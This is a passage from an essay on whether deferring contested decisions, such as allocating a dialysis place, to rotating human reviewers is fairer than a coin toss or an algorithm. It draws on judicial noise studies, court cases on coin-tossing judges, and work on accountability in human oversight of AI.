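The evidence that a judge's career shapes her values, and that her values then decide the case, is only suggestive. Even if a clerk assigns cases to judges at random, judges choose their own careers, and lawyers who go into enforcement may already think differently from those who defend immigrants. Years in enforcement could also teach a judge to recognize false claims, or make her too quick to suspect them, and either would change her beliefs about facts, not necessarily her values. Any general theory of how men and women judge would have to explain why the difference between the sexes among asylum officers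 was small and ran in the opposite direction, with men granting 44% of claims and women 41%.

*Judicial Errors* also uses the disagreements to measure each Canadian judge's quality. Quality rose with experience and fell with workload, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from inexperience or fatigue. More training or a lighter caseload might reduce this kind of disagreement, but neither would do much about a sincere disagreement over years of life and years of waiting.

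Legal representation has the largest effect on an applicant's chances. In the American data, 45.6% of applicants with a lawyer won, compared with 16.3% of those without one. Some of this difference is presumably because lawyers prefer stronger cases. Representation can easily distort comparisons between cities, because lawyers may be easier to find in some than in others. It explains gaps between judges in the same court less well, because random assignment should give each judge about the same share of applicants with lawyers. It could still contribute to those gaps if some judges allow applicants more time to find a lawyer or respond more to a well-prepared case.

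The asylum evidence therefore supports the claim that who decides often matters a lot. It can't show how much of the effect would remain if everyone agreed on the facts.

### Identical files and three kinds of noise

Giving the same files to many judges shows their disagreement on each case directly, without any concern about how cases were assigned. In *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), 208 US federal judges proposed sentences for the same sixteen hypothetical cases. All the judges chose prison in only three cases.

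Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use these results in their book *Noise* to separate different kinds of unwanted variation in judgment:

- **Level noise** is variation in how severe judges are on average. A judge who gives everybody longer sentences than her colleagues do adds to it.
- **Pattern noise** is variation in how judges respond to particular cases, once their average severity is taken into account. One judge might be unusually hard on fraud and easy on robbery, while another with the same average does the reverse.
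- **Occasion noise** is variation within one person, who might decide the same case differently in another mood or at another time of day.

The average sentence in the experiment was 7.0 years. Judges' sentences for the same case typically differed from that case's average by about 3.4 years (the standard deviation). Kahneman and colleagues put level noise and pattern noise at 2.4 years each. The squares of these two figures add up to roughly the square of the total (2.4² + 2.4² ≈ 3.4²), so each accounts for half of the variance.

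Asylum grant rates mainly reflect level noise, because a grant rate is an average. In the sentencing experiment, a researcher who knew only each judge's average would have missed half the variance. The proportion may be different in asylum courts, but the disagreement among Canadian judges with equal approval rates is consistent with pattern and occasion noise.

Pattern noise seems especially relevant to contested value questions. One dialysis reviewer could consistently prioritize waiting time while her colleague consistently prioritizes life-years. Over a year, they might favor the younger patient equally often but disagree about which younger patients to favor, so an auditor who compared only their averages would miss the disagreement.

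The main worry about such experiments is that judges may decide hypothetical cases differently from real ones. Fischman lists the usual criticisms in his discussion of a similar survey of judges, by Partridge and Eldridge in 1974. Judges in a survey hear no advocates, do not have to write an opinion defending the result, and know that nobody will serve the sentence. They might be more careful, and agree more often, when something is at stake. Fischman considers sentencing councils a more credible source because their members separately recommend a sentence for an actual offender before they discuss the case.

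Two judges who read the same file can still hold different factual beliefs, such as how likely the defendant is to offend again. An experiment in which each judge sentences each case only once also cannot separate stable patterns from passing moods, so the 2.4 years of pattern noise probably includes some occasion noise.

### The same person on another day

Separating the two requires asking the same person again. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked survey participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, a choice very close to the dialysis case. They repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. On the controversial questions, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. Changes were more common on questions that people found difficult or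 took longer to answer.

The experimenters stipulated the facts about the patients, so participants did not have to judge whether a witness was lying or guess which patient had the better prognosis. This makes the study better evidence about values than the asylum court evidence. However, participants were answering a survey and did not have to face the patient they didn't choose. Professional reviewers with a written policy and years of practice might be more consistent. But participants who saw the same question repeatedly may have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

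A changed answer isn't always noise. A reviewer who thinks about a hard case for a week and changes her mind for a good reason is doing what we would want. But if she goes back and forth over ten sessions with no new information, it is difficult to say which answer was her considered view.

This kind of instability somewhat broadens the laundering objection, because the verdict could depend on the day as well as on who is on duty. Suppose each of the ten dialysis reviewers has a usual answer, six for the first patient and four for the second, and departs from it at random 10% of the time. A reviewer who decided the same case twice would contradict herself 18% of the time. Two reviewers drawn independently would disagree about 49% of the time, compared with 48% if every reviewer always gave her usual answer. With these numbers, the verdict depends much more on which reviewer is on duty than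 on random variation in her answers.

Asking twice would also help a hospital tell whether its ten reviewers all hold firm views, or whether only two do and the other eight pick at random. Ten firm reviewers would all give the same answers again, whereas about 40% of the answers would change in the mostly undecided group.

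## Whether a human verdict is arbitrary in the way a coin toss is

A reviewer's verdict can be as arbitrary as a coin toss in one sense and not in another, because people use the word "arbitrary" for several different complaints. Some of these fit a reviewer and a coin equally well, while others fit only one of them. Two dialysis reviewers would disagree 48% of the time, which is a reason to say that the hospital might as well toss a coin, but a reviewer, unlike a coin, thinks about the patients.

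### What "arbitrary" can mean

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, discuss employers and lenders that screen applicants with software, though they think their argument about individual decisions applies more widely. They start with three possible meanings of "arbitrary": unpredictable, unconstrained by rules or standards set in advance, or unreasonable.

Patients can't predict the dialysis verdict because they don't know who will be on duty. A nurse who knows both the rota and the reviewers can predict it better, whereas nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin. Samaha distinguishes processes that give every outcome an equal chance, as a fair coin does, from those that have no connection with any sound basis for the decision, which he calls orthogonally random. His example of the second kind is the New York police practice of searching the bag of every nth subway passenger.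 A hospital rota is also random in this second way, even if the manager printed it a month ago.

Unpredictability doesn't obviously wrong anyone. People need to plan, but Creel and Hellman doubt that this gives them a general right to predictable decisions. An employer might create such a right by advertising the qualifications she wants, since applicants then spend time and effort relying on the advertisement. If the hospital had told patients that waiting time would decide, and a reviewer then went by years of life, the second patient could complain that the hospital broke its promise, but the unpredictability itself would not have wronged him.

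A verdict can also be arbitrary because no rule constrains it. The dialysis reviewers do have rules, which forbid choosing a patient for having nicer clothes. But the rules don't set how much a year of life counts against a year of waiting, and that is all the reviewers disagree about. The coin toss is more constrained, because heads always means the first patient. It is also hard to call software arbitrary in this sense, because it follows fixed rules too.

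Someone might insist that people also be able to understand the rule. Creel and Hellman reply that explanations are valuable for other reasons: they help expose forbidden grounds such as race, show applicants what they could improve, and let them correct false information. If a reviewer writes that a patient's heart is failing and it isn't, the patient can say so. That benefit doesn't help with the dialysis case, where everyone already agrees on the facts.

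Creel and Hellman find the third meaning, unreasonable, the most plausible, and they divide it by whether the reason must serve the good of the public, the affected person or the decision-maker. For lenders they set the first two aside. A lender who neglects any duty she has to serve the public does wrong, but calling her decision "arbitrary" adds nothing. The rejected borrower can still complain that she chose for no reason at all, or used a method poorly suited to her own aims. One mistake doesn't prove this, because every method makes mistakes. The borrower would have to show that another method would do better across all cases, given the evidence the lender had.

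A hospital, unlike a lender, clearly owes the public and its patients good reasons for how it uses a scarce place. More years of life and a longer wait are both good reasons, so a verdict for either patient would meet that standard.

Whether the rota is a good method depends on the hospital's aim. If the hospital wants to save as many years of life as possible, the rota is a bad method, because four of the ten reviewers will favor waiting time. If it wants to reflect what its staff think, always following the majority would do that better. The rota suits an aim such as giving each view a share of the cases. A hospital might well have that aim, but probably few have adopted a rota to pursue it.

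Tossing a coin can also be reasonable. Creel and Hellman point out that a person may have a reason to decide by lottery, such as believing it is the fairest method. That reason explains why she used a lottery, but she has no further reason for choosing the patient it selects.

### Unchecked power and checkerboard laws

Political philosophers use "arbitrary" in another sense, to describe a kind of power. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that one person has arbitrary power over another if he can interfere in her life as he pleases and nothing forces him to consider her interests and opinions. A slave with a kind master is still subject to arbitrary power, since the master could stop being kind.

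Unlike a coin, a reviewer whom nobody can question or overrule has this kind of power over both patients and could abuse it, however decent she is. In this sense her verdict can be more arbitrary than a coin toss. Some American judges have reasoned similarly. Samaha describes a 1968 appeals court decision about public housing in New York, where applicants said officials had no discernible method for choosing among them. The court called such discretion "an intolerable invitation to abuse" and suggested choosing among equally qualified applicants by lot or by date of application. A few years earlier, another court had preferred a lottery to official discretion over liquor licenses because it worried about graft.

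In 1998, by contrast, four Supreme Court justices were willing to leave states wide discretion over clemency for prisoners, but gave a coin toss as an example of a decision that courts might have to stop. There seems to be no settled view on whether a coin toss or an unsupervised official's decision is more arbitrary.

The last complaint is that the hospital treats like cases differently. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a law that banned abortion for women born in even years and allowed it for women born in odd ones. Each side of a divided public would get about half of what it wanted, yet almost everybody would find the law absurd. Dworkin called such laws "checkerboard" laws. He argued that they seem absurd because the state would be acting without integrity, since it would have to endorse a principle to justify half of the law and reject the same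 principle to justify the rest.

A rota of reviewers can lead a hospital to contradict itself without anybody planning it. Suppose a second pair of patients arrives on Tuesday with the same prospects and waiting times as Monday's pair. The hospital records on Monday that years of life matter more, and on Tuesday that waiting matters more. A coin might also treat the two pairs differently, but the reviewers do worse on Dworkin's test because a coin wouldn't commit the hospital to contradictory views about which matters more.

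In the hospital's defense, Dworkin was criticizing legislatures that split a principle on purpose, whereas the reviewers honestly disagree, and each may apply one principle to every case she sees. That defense weakens once the managers know about the split and keep the rota anyway.

Creel and Hellman doubt that "treat like cases alike" is a separate complaint. They draw on Peter Westen's argument that people are alike only relative to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman who make widgets equally well are alike for a factory's purposes but not for a basketball team's. If the factory's software selects her and rejects him, it is bad at finding widget makers, which is the earlier complaint about a method that doesn't suit its aims. They also note that the principle would require consistent mistakes, because software that wrongly rejects one applicant ought to reject everyone like him.

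This argument is less convincing for the two dialysis pairs. The pairs are alike whether the purpose is to save years of life or to reward waiting, so neither purpose could justify opposite verdicts. Monday's and Tuesday's verdicts could each be acceptable on their own, so objecting that they are opposite is different from objecting that the rota serves the hospital's aims badly.

So at least two of these complaints, about unchecked power and unlike treatment, can apply to a reviewer at least as well as to a coin. Whether the complaint about unsuitable methods applies depends on what the hospital is trying to achieve. The verdict is also unpredictable, and the rules leave it open, but neither fact alone seems to give the losing patient much of a grievance.

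### One odd employer and a thousand identical ones

Creel and Hellman argue that an isolated decision, even one that is arbitrary in some sense, usually wrongs nobody. They imagine a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. Her method is irrational, but that irrationality wrongs the people she turns away only if she owes it to them to pursue her own interests efficiently. That would be a strange duty, because she can be obliged to consider how her choices affect other people without being obliged to serve herself well.

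They allow exceptions, such as when the manager has made a promise or invited people to rely on certain criteria. In criminal justice, the interests at stake are serious enough to create a duty to be accurate. Refusing to hire someone because of race is also wrong, but they don't count this as an exception, since it would be wrong even if it served the employer's aims.

The situation changes if every employer cares about purple shoelaces. This is plausible, because over a third of the Fortune 100 companies were using the same automated screening product by 2021. Programs from different companies can also share a quirk if they learn from the same data. One program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans had learned to recognize the word "PORTABLE", which the portable scanner stamped on its images. The word was associated with pneumonia because patients who arrived by ambulance were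 more likely both to have the disease and to have had that type of scan.

Creel and Hellman call systems that make uniform judgments across much of a sector "algorithmic leviathans". Under such a system, an applicant with an unlucky quirk in her file could fail everywhere. They think that shutting a person out of a whole area of opportunity is a serious matter on many moral theories, whether the rule is arbitrary or sensible. A sensible rule has some justification, although even that may not be enough. They want to break up the uniformity first.

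A decision-maker can use several programs and draw one at random for each decision, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed in 2017. In Creel and Hellman's example, ten of a thousand applicants are qualified. One program finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. Each makes one mistake in a thousand, so the employer has no reason of her own to prefer either. Juan never gets an interview if every employer uses the first program, but he and Alice will both get some if employers draw between the two.

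Human disagreement can have the same effect, which gives deferral a better defense than accuracy does. Suppose a patient has waited a long time but has fewer years to gain than his rivals. A machine that applies the majority view would turn him down every time in favor of a patient with better prospects, and so would the same machine in the next city. If human reviewers split six to four against him, he has a 40% chance at each opening. If he competes for five openings against similar rivals, with a reviewer drawn independently each time, his chance of losing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, compared with 100% under the machine.

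Scattered verdicts don't create any extra dialysis places, though, so when this patient gets one, somebody with more years to gain goes without. The employer in the example loses nothing by drawing lots between two equally good programs. The hospital does lose something, because its reviewers have different aims rather than making different mistakes in pursuit of the same one. A mixture of their verdicts will save fewer years of life than one policy and reward waiting less than the other.

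A hospital can also get varied answers without deferring to people. Creel and Hellman say that having a person check a random selection of results amounts to adding a second method of classification, which doesn't require a person. The hospital could write one program that favors years and another that favors waiting, and choose between them at random. Its human reviewers would stop providing variety if they all learned to copy the machine's recommendation.

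### If there is only one chance

The argument from scale depends on people getting further chances, so a single irreversible decision is a hard test for it. Suppose neither patient can survive until another place opens, so the loser gets no second chance. The second patient would still prefer a 40% chance to none, but the first would prefer certainty to a 60% chance. One can still argue that each patient deserves some chance, but that argument supports lotteries in general and has nothing to do with avoiding uniformity.

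Creel and Hellman's own reasoning also makes it harder to call this decision harmless. They say that exclusion matters more when it is more complete and the stakes are higher. A single refusal completely excludes a patient who can reach only one hospital and needs the place to survive. The exception for criminal justice would plausibly apply here too, since the stakes are just as high. But a duty to be accurate only requires the hospital to get the prognosis and waiting time right. Once it has done so, there is nothing left to be accurate about, and the hospital still has to justify how it chooses.

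In 1972, the US Supreme Court justices who struck down the existing system of capital sentencing compared it to a lottery and to being struck by lightning, because they could see no meaningful difference between the people it condemned and the people it spared. A few years later, the court also rejected laws that imposed the death penalty automatically for first-degree murder. Those laws would have been uniform, but the court wanted juries and judges to consider each defendant individually, even though open-ended judgment risks making sentencing arbitrary again.

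The military draft went differently. The United States used a lottery in 1969 to decide which men to call up for the Vietnam War, and Samaha found no sign that anyone asked a judge to condemn it for being random. Some men did sue, but they argued that the lottery wasn't random enough because officials had mixed the birthdays badly, making dates late in the year more likely to be drawn early.

High stakes therefore can't fully explain hostility to chance. Scarcity may be part of the explanation. A state can spare every prisoner, so it needs a reason for each one it executes. An army that needs only some of the eligible men has to pass over the others, and a hospital with one dialysis place for two patients has to turn one away. The dialysis case looks more like the draft than like execution, which makes some element of chance easier to accept.

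### Judges who tossed coins

Courts are much less tolerant of chance in their own verdicts. A judge who decides a case by coin toss risks punishment as well as reversal. Louisiana sanctioned a judge for merely appearing to decide guilt that way, whatever his actual basis. The one clear exception Samaha found is the division of jointly owned land, where some states let a court split the land into plots of roughly equal value and assign them by lot.

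The most sympathetic example is Helen Brown, a family court judge in Michigan. A father and the children's maternal grandparents were arguing over who would have the children on Christmas Eve and who on Christmas Day. Brown encouraged them to agree, but they couldn't. She found both sides' arguments equally compelling, so she ordered a coin toss, which gave the father Christmas Eve. The state's highest court censured her in 2003, though she also faced an unrelated charge involving a charity. Samaha considers the toss perfectly rational. Nobody accused Brown of laziness or misunderstanding the arguments, and another judge might have settled the question by quietly preferring fathers or older couples.

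A better-known Virginia case is easy to misreport because the judge did more than toss a coin. The state's Supreme Court removed Judge James Michael Shull from office in November 2007. The Associated Press headline, *Judge Booted for Flipping Coin to Decide* (2007), mentioned only the coin, although the story began with another incident. The court's opinion, *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull* (Keenan 2007), describes misconduct in two separate cases. In one, Shull twice tossed a coin in the courtroom to decide which parent would get the preferred part of a holiday visit. In the other, he twice made a woman lower her pants in court so that he could inspect a wound on her thigh. She had no lawyer, and he knew that she had been in a mental health facility. During the same hearing, he phoned a hospital to check a disputed fact without the parties taking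 part.

Keenan called Shull's conduct in that hearing "even more egregious" than the coin toss. She also noted that a disciplinary commission had already heard complaints about the way he treated litigants in 2004. The court had to choose between censure and removal, and since 1971 it had removed only one other judge. The case is therefore poor evidence that a coin toss alone would end a judge's career, and Brown's censure suggests it might not.

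The opinion still strongly condemns the coin toss. Keenan wrote that it denigrated the litigants and suggests that courts ignore the evidence and the law. Shull had initially argued that neither parent objected, that he was trying to get them to settle, and that he wanted to show them his own award would be "as random as a coin toss". He later admitted that the toss was wrong. His original defense resembles the laundering objection, since he was telling the parents that a considered order from him would have been just as random.

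Samaha's puzzle is that courts punish judges for deciding cases by coin toss but assign cases to judges by lottery. The federal district court in Manhattan had 28 judgeships and more than 17,000 new cases in 2007, and its rules told the clerk to assign cases randomly "in public view". Suppose the Virginia parents had come before a court with two judges, one who tended to favor mothers in holiday disputes and another who tended to favor fathers. A clerk could have settled the dispute by drawing a judge's name, without anyone facing discipline.

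### What a judge has that a coin lacks

One difference is that people can argue with a judge. Samaha credits this point to the legal scholar John Coons, who wrote in 1987 that assigning judges at random preserves "the opportunity to persuade a rational arbiter". A litigant who draws an unsympathetic judge may still change the judge's mind.

How much this is worth depends on the reviewers. If six of them are firmly committed to years of life and the other four to waiting time, no argument will change the result. If two have firm views and the other eight are undecided, a good argument could change it. But undecided reviewers are likely to face balanced arguments, and in Katz and Sandroni's model, a judge who studies balanced arguments ends up with the opinion she started with. The dialysis reviewers also decide from files, so a hospital that wanted to claim Coons's advantage would at least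 have to let patients put their case to the reviewer.

Coons wrote that people "resist having their noses rubbed in the randomness of the system". He thought that if randomness was inevitable, it had to appear indirectly, and even covertly, in the choice of a human decider. Taken literally, this amounts to recommending the practice that the laundering objection is about.

A second difference is that judges have reasons and usually state them. Officials arguably owe this to the people whose lives they affect, as a way of treating them as rational agents. Samaha replies that courts don't consistently honor such a duty, since juries give verdicts without explanation, trial judges make snap rulings on evidence, and supreme courts often decline cases without saying why. Samaha adds that if the duty exists, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also cover the assignment of a judge, when so much can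 depend on it. A court can point to good general reasons for assigning judges by lot, but there are sometimes good general reasons for deciding the merits by lot too.

The first of these answers is the weaker one. Courts sometimes fail to explain themselves, but that doesn't show that explanations are unimportant, and an unexplained ruling on a piece of evidence matters less than an unexplained verdict. The second answer is harder to reject, because a hospital that believes it owes each patient a reason can't easily dismiss the choice of reviewer as a clerical detail if it knows that the choice will often decide who gets the place.

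Keenan evidently thought a coin toss was insulting, and some are. Samaha mentions a judge who made two bickering lawyers settle a scheduling dispute by playing a game. But he sees nothing inherently disrespectful in a judge who works hard on a case, openly admits to having no further reasons to favor either side, and explains why chance is the appropriate response. He regards this as a sign of humility and thinks it can be more respectful than the alternatives, such as presenting an improper motive as a convincing rationale.

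A ban on coin tosses may encourage judges to persuade themselves that they are more certain than they should be, or to stick to a first impression so that they don't discover the case is a tie. They may also know that it's a tie and write as though it weren't. The legal system also has official tiebreakers, which favor different sides. In an ordinary civil case, the defendant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. A prisoner challenging a conviction wins if the judge can't tell whether a constitutional error at trial was harmless. But a state is allowed to require a death sentence when the considerations for and against it are equal. Each of these rules needs its own defense, and Samaha doubts that all of them are better than a coin toss.

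He still thinks the ban is defensible. Lotteries are so easy to run that lazy judges might use them too often, and nobody has a precise test for when the reasons have run out. A judge who isn't allowed to toss a coin may also look harder for a good answer. These are practical arguments about imperfect judges, and they also apply to tired dialysis reviewers. They support making the reviewer think about the case, but they don't show that her verdict depends less on chance once she has done so.

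### Why this verdict and not the other reviewer's

Suppose the reviewer on duty gives the place to the first patient and writes that this patient will gain more years. If the second patient asks why, the reviewer can truthfully tell him that she thinks those extra years matter more than his longer wait. There is no such reason behind the result of a coin toss, so her verdict is not arbitrary in quite the same way.

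But he may have heard that four of the ten reviewers would have chosen him, and want to know why he got this verdict instead of theirs. He got it because this reviewer was on duty and those four weren't. Her belief that the first patient's extra years matter more supports her verdict, but it doesn't explain the difference, because the four knew about the extra years too and believed the opposite just as sincerely.

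One could object that this standard would make every moral judgment arbitrary. The reviewer might have valued waiting time more if she had grown up in another family, and no one can give a reason for having had one childhood instead of another. This is a fair defense of the reviewer but a less persuasive one of the hospital, which doesn't have to rely on one person's upbringing. It employs all ten reviewers and could ask the others what they think, but it chose to select one by rota.

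The missing explanation also matters less when the reviewers mostly agree. If nine in ten would have chosen the first patient, the hospital can tell the losing patient that nearly anyone looking at these facts would have done the same, which is most of what he wanted to know. If only six in ten would have, the hospital can tell him little more than that he was somewhat less likely to win.

A verdict can have a reason without a human reviewer. Creel and Hellman consider it an advantage of drawing programs at random that each successful candidate is still chosen for a reason, because some program ranked her among the best. Similarly, a hospital that drew between a program favoring years of life and one favoring time spent waiting could tell the second patient why the chosen program ranked the first patient higher. It could not explain why he hadn't drawn the other program any better than it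 could explain a reviewer assigned by rota. Comparing deferral with a coin toss therefore makes it look better than it should, because the alternative to deferring is a decision by a machine, and a machine that counts years of life can also have a reason for its choice.

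## Whether a named decision-maker makes the verdict accountable

The losing patient can hold a reviewer accountable for her reasons, which he can't do with a program. According to the first of the main replies to the laundering objection, deferral therefore gives the verdict someone who is responsible for it. But "responsible" has several meanings, and some fit a reviewer of a contested case better than others.

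### Four kinds of responsibility

Most writers on AI and responsibility worry that nobody will be responsible for what AI does. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher 2022) describes a European Commission report on self-driving cars that lists five kinds of responsibility that could be missing. After an accident, there may be nobody to explain it publicly, nobody to blame and nobody to pay damages. Beforehand, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it and nobody who tries to become someone who takes such duties seriously. Four kinds of responsibility matter most for a dialysis reviewer.

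The first is causal. The reviewer helped cause the outcome, since the second patient would have the place if she had chosen him. But the manager who wrote the rota did too. If the reviewer is one of the six who favor the first patient, four of her nine colleagues would have decided the other way, so replacing her with a random colleague would have had a 44% chance of changing the result.

To be blameworthy, a person must also have done something wrong and have no good excuse. A reviewer who took a bribe or never opened the files is blameworthy, but not one who read them carefully and thought that years of life mattered more.

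Answerability means being open to a demand for one's reasons and obliged to give them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain how it differs from blame. Someone who has to answer for an action can justify it by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or excuse it by admitting a fault but showing that it would be unfair to blame her. She can be blamed only if she can do neither. Answerability is also owed to particular people. The second patient is entitled to ask for the reviewer's reasons because her job was to protect his interests as well as the first patient's, and he keeps that entitlement even if she has no good answer.

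Legal liability, finally, means that a court can punish someone or make her pay damages. It depends on local law and does not always accompany the other three, as when an insurer pays for damage it did not cause. Someone who sues a professional for negligence usually has to show that the professional fell below the standard of a competent colleague. A careful dialysis reviewer has at least three competent colleagues who agree with her, whichever patient she picks, so she probably faces little risk of liability.

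A conscientious reviewer therefore bears causal responsibility and answerability, but hardly any blame or liability. Causal responsibility can't support the reply by itself, because a coin also causes outcomes, so the reply has to rest on answerability.

### What a lottery can't offer

Suppose the second patient asks the reviewer why he lost. She has to tell him something, and she knew this when she was deciding. That gave her a reason to read the files twice and to drop any thought she would be embarrassed to defend. If she changed her mind as a result, step 5 of the objection is false.

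He can also correct her about more than the facts. If she has underestimated what years of waiting do to a person, he can tell her so, and she may judge the next case better. When the decision is made by drawing slips from a box, complaints don't affect later draws unless a manager changes the slips.

A named decision-maker also has to live with her choice. Danaher draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who contrasted conflicts between beliefs with conflicts between desires. Someone who thinks he got married on a Friday, and then finds out that the date on the certificate was a Saturday, stops believing it was a Friday. But someone who wanted to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and chose Aruba, may go on wishing he had seen New York. Williams thought moral conflicts are like conflicts between desires. A doctor who can save only one of two patients still feels an obligation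 to the other, and her regret is a sign that his claim was real. A losing patient might reasonably care that somebody feels this regret about him.

A supporter of lotteries could point out that someone has to set up the lottery, and that this person can also explain herself, accept correction and have regrets. But, as with a coin toss, she can explain only the method, not the choice of patient.

### If neither verdict was wrong

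But the reviewer could have defended the opposite verdict just as well. Having to give reasons rules out choosing a patient because he has friends on the hospital board, but it doesn't rule out either verdict in the dialysis case. Each of the ten reviewers could justify her choice in Baum and colleagues' sense, by showing that there was nothing wrong with it. So answerability excludes bad verdicts but doesn't help to choose between two defensible ones. If the system defers only questions on which both answers are defensible, most of the benefit of answerability comes from preventing carelessness and abuse.

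Answerability has somewhat more effect over a series of cases, because someone can ask a reviewer to reconcile her conflicting verdicts. This gives her a motive to keep her own verdicts consistent, but not to make them consistent with her colleagues' verdicts.

Baum and colleagues think that someone can have to answer for an outcome even when she did nothing wrong. They call this "strict moral answerability", after the legal offenses that a person can commit without intending harm or being careless. Their example is a research leader whose AI agent handles her mail and exposes a confidential draft in a way that nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that she has nothing to answer for, because she had no opportunity to respond to the danger when it arose. The reply, taken from Kiener, is that she had an earlier opportunity. It was her job to protect confidential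 work, and she could take precautions against leaks in general even if she couldn't foresee this one. She therefore owes the injured colleague an explanation, though perhaps not an apology.

This argument is less useful for the dialysis reviewer than it first appears. One of the two patients had to go without, and no precaution by the reviewer could have prevented that. But the hospital's managers could have prevented the verdict from depending on the rota by writing a rule about how much waiting time counts. If anybody is strictly answerable for that dependence, it is the managers.

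### Whether naming the reviewer shields the hospital

In principle the hospital can hold the reviewer fully to account for her judgment and the managers fully to account for the rota. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is like a pie, in which a bigger slice for one person leaves less for the others. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, similarly argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

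People looking for someone to blame often stop at the first name they find. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green makes two criticisms of these policies.

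The first is that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. London police officers using live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrule risk-assessment software, but frequently to detain people it recommended releasing. His second criticism is that requiring oversight makes flawed systems look safe and moves responsibility from the officials and companies behind them to front-line staff.

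Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested because of a false facial recognition match. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the department had chosen to use the system, which the chief said was wrong 96% of the time.

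The first criticism doesn't apply well to deferral. Green is writing about people who check an algorithm's answer, whereas the dialysis reviewer gives her own, and in a contested case there is no correct answer for her to miss. The criticism would apply better if the system sent her a recommendation along with the files. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that policymakers may confuse the presence of a human with human judgment. He reports that people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers became worse at noticing even its obvious errors.

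The second criticism applies more directly, and Green thinks it would hold even if people were good at oversight. The managers, not the reviewer, decided that one person should settle each case alone and that the rules should leave open how much waiting time should count. If the second patient complains and the hospital sends him the reviewer's reasons, he will find them respectable and may never learn that his real complaint is against the managers.

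Elish (2019) gave this kind of arrangement its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when there was too little. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

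The comparison with deferral is imperfect because Elish's operators struggled to control a machine they couldn't see into, while the dialysis reviewer fully controls which patient gets the place. She is more like a crumple zone for the hospital's policy. It is fair to question her about her own judgment, but she also faces questions, in the hospital's place, about why it has no rule and why nobody asked her colleagues.

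Wilson, Swana and colleagues modeled the newer term "humanwashing" on "greenwashing" in *Humanwashing* (2026). It means using phrases like "human in the loop" to make a system sound better than it is. Companies can have legal reasons to do this. A proposed European directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies an incentive to say a human was involved without saying more. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on the decision and what evidence there is for it. If there is no evident effect, the claim is probably humanwashing.

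Deferral passes this test easily. It counts as what *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) calls an "endpoint action", in which the machine does some of the work and then a person's answer becomes the result. The paper contrasts this with "trivial monitoring", where the person can stop the machine but can't otherwise change what it produces. The dialysis reviewer's effect on the verdict could hardly be larger, which is why the choice of reviewer matters so much. Giving reviewers more power would be a good remedy for humanwashing but would make the laundering problem worse.

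### How much choice it takes to feel responsible

It helps if reviewers who carry responsibility also feel it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this feeling changes when software narrows a person's options. They analysed responses from 274 of the 280 people they recruited online. Participants watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone, which ran into trouble such as bad weather in every video. After each one, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions shown on screen or reject them all.

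A simulated AI system grayed out some of the actions as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the final video every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about responsibility on a seven-point scale.

People with only one action available felt less responsible than those in any other group. They also felt they had understood the situation less well and had done less to cause the crash. But people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups, and ratings of the AI's differed only between the one-action and six-action groups. The one-action group, which felt least responsible, made the best decisions, while the other three did about equally well.

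People in the one-action group could still reject the AI's choice, but they hardly ever did. Across all the groups, participants rejected all the actions offered less than 2% of the time. Faas and colleagues call such an option a pseudo-choice and argue that it isn't enough to make someone responsible.

The participants were not drone experts, and nothing real was at stake. More importantly, the experiment tested drone oversight rather than disagreement about values. Every video before the last had a right action, which the experimenters knew. The experimenters also measured how responsible participants felt, which may differ from how responsible they were.

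With those limits in mind, the result suggests that a dialysis reviewer would feel responsible because she has two real options, and that she might not if the system grayed out one of the patients. But her feeling wouldn't show whether the verdict depended on the rota. She would presumably feel just as responsible if all nine colleagues agreed with her as if four disagreed.

### When it may be better that nobody bears the blame

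Danaher questions whether anyone should have to carry this responsibility. He is interested in tragic choices, in which a person can't meet one moral obligation without sacrificing another, such as deciding which of two patients to save. He thinks such choices are common because people value many different things that are hard to measure on one scale, and because each person is unique, so helping one doesn't cancel what we owe to another.

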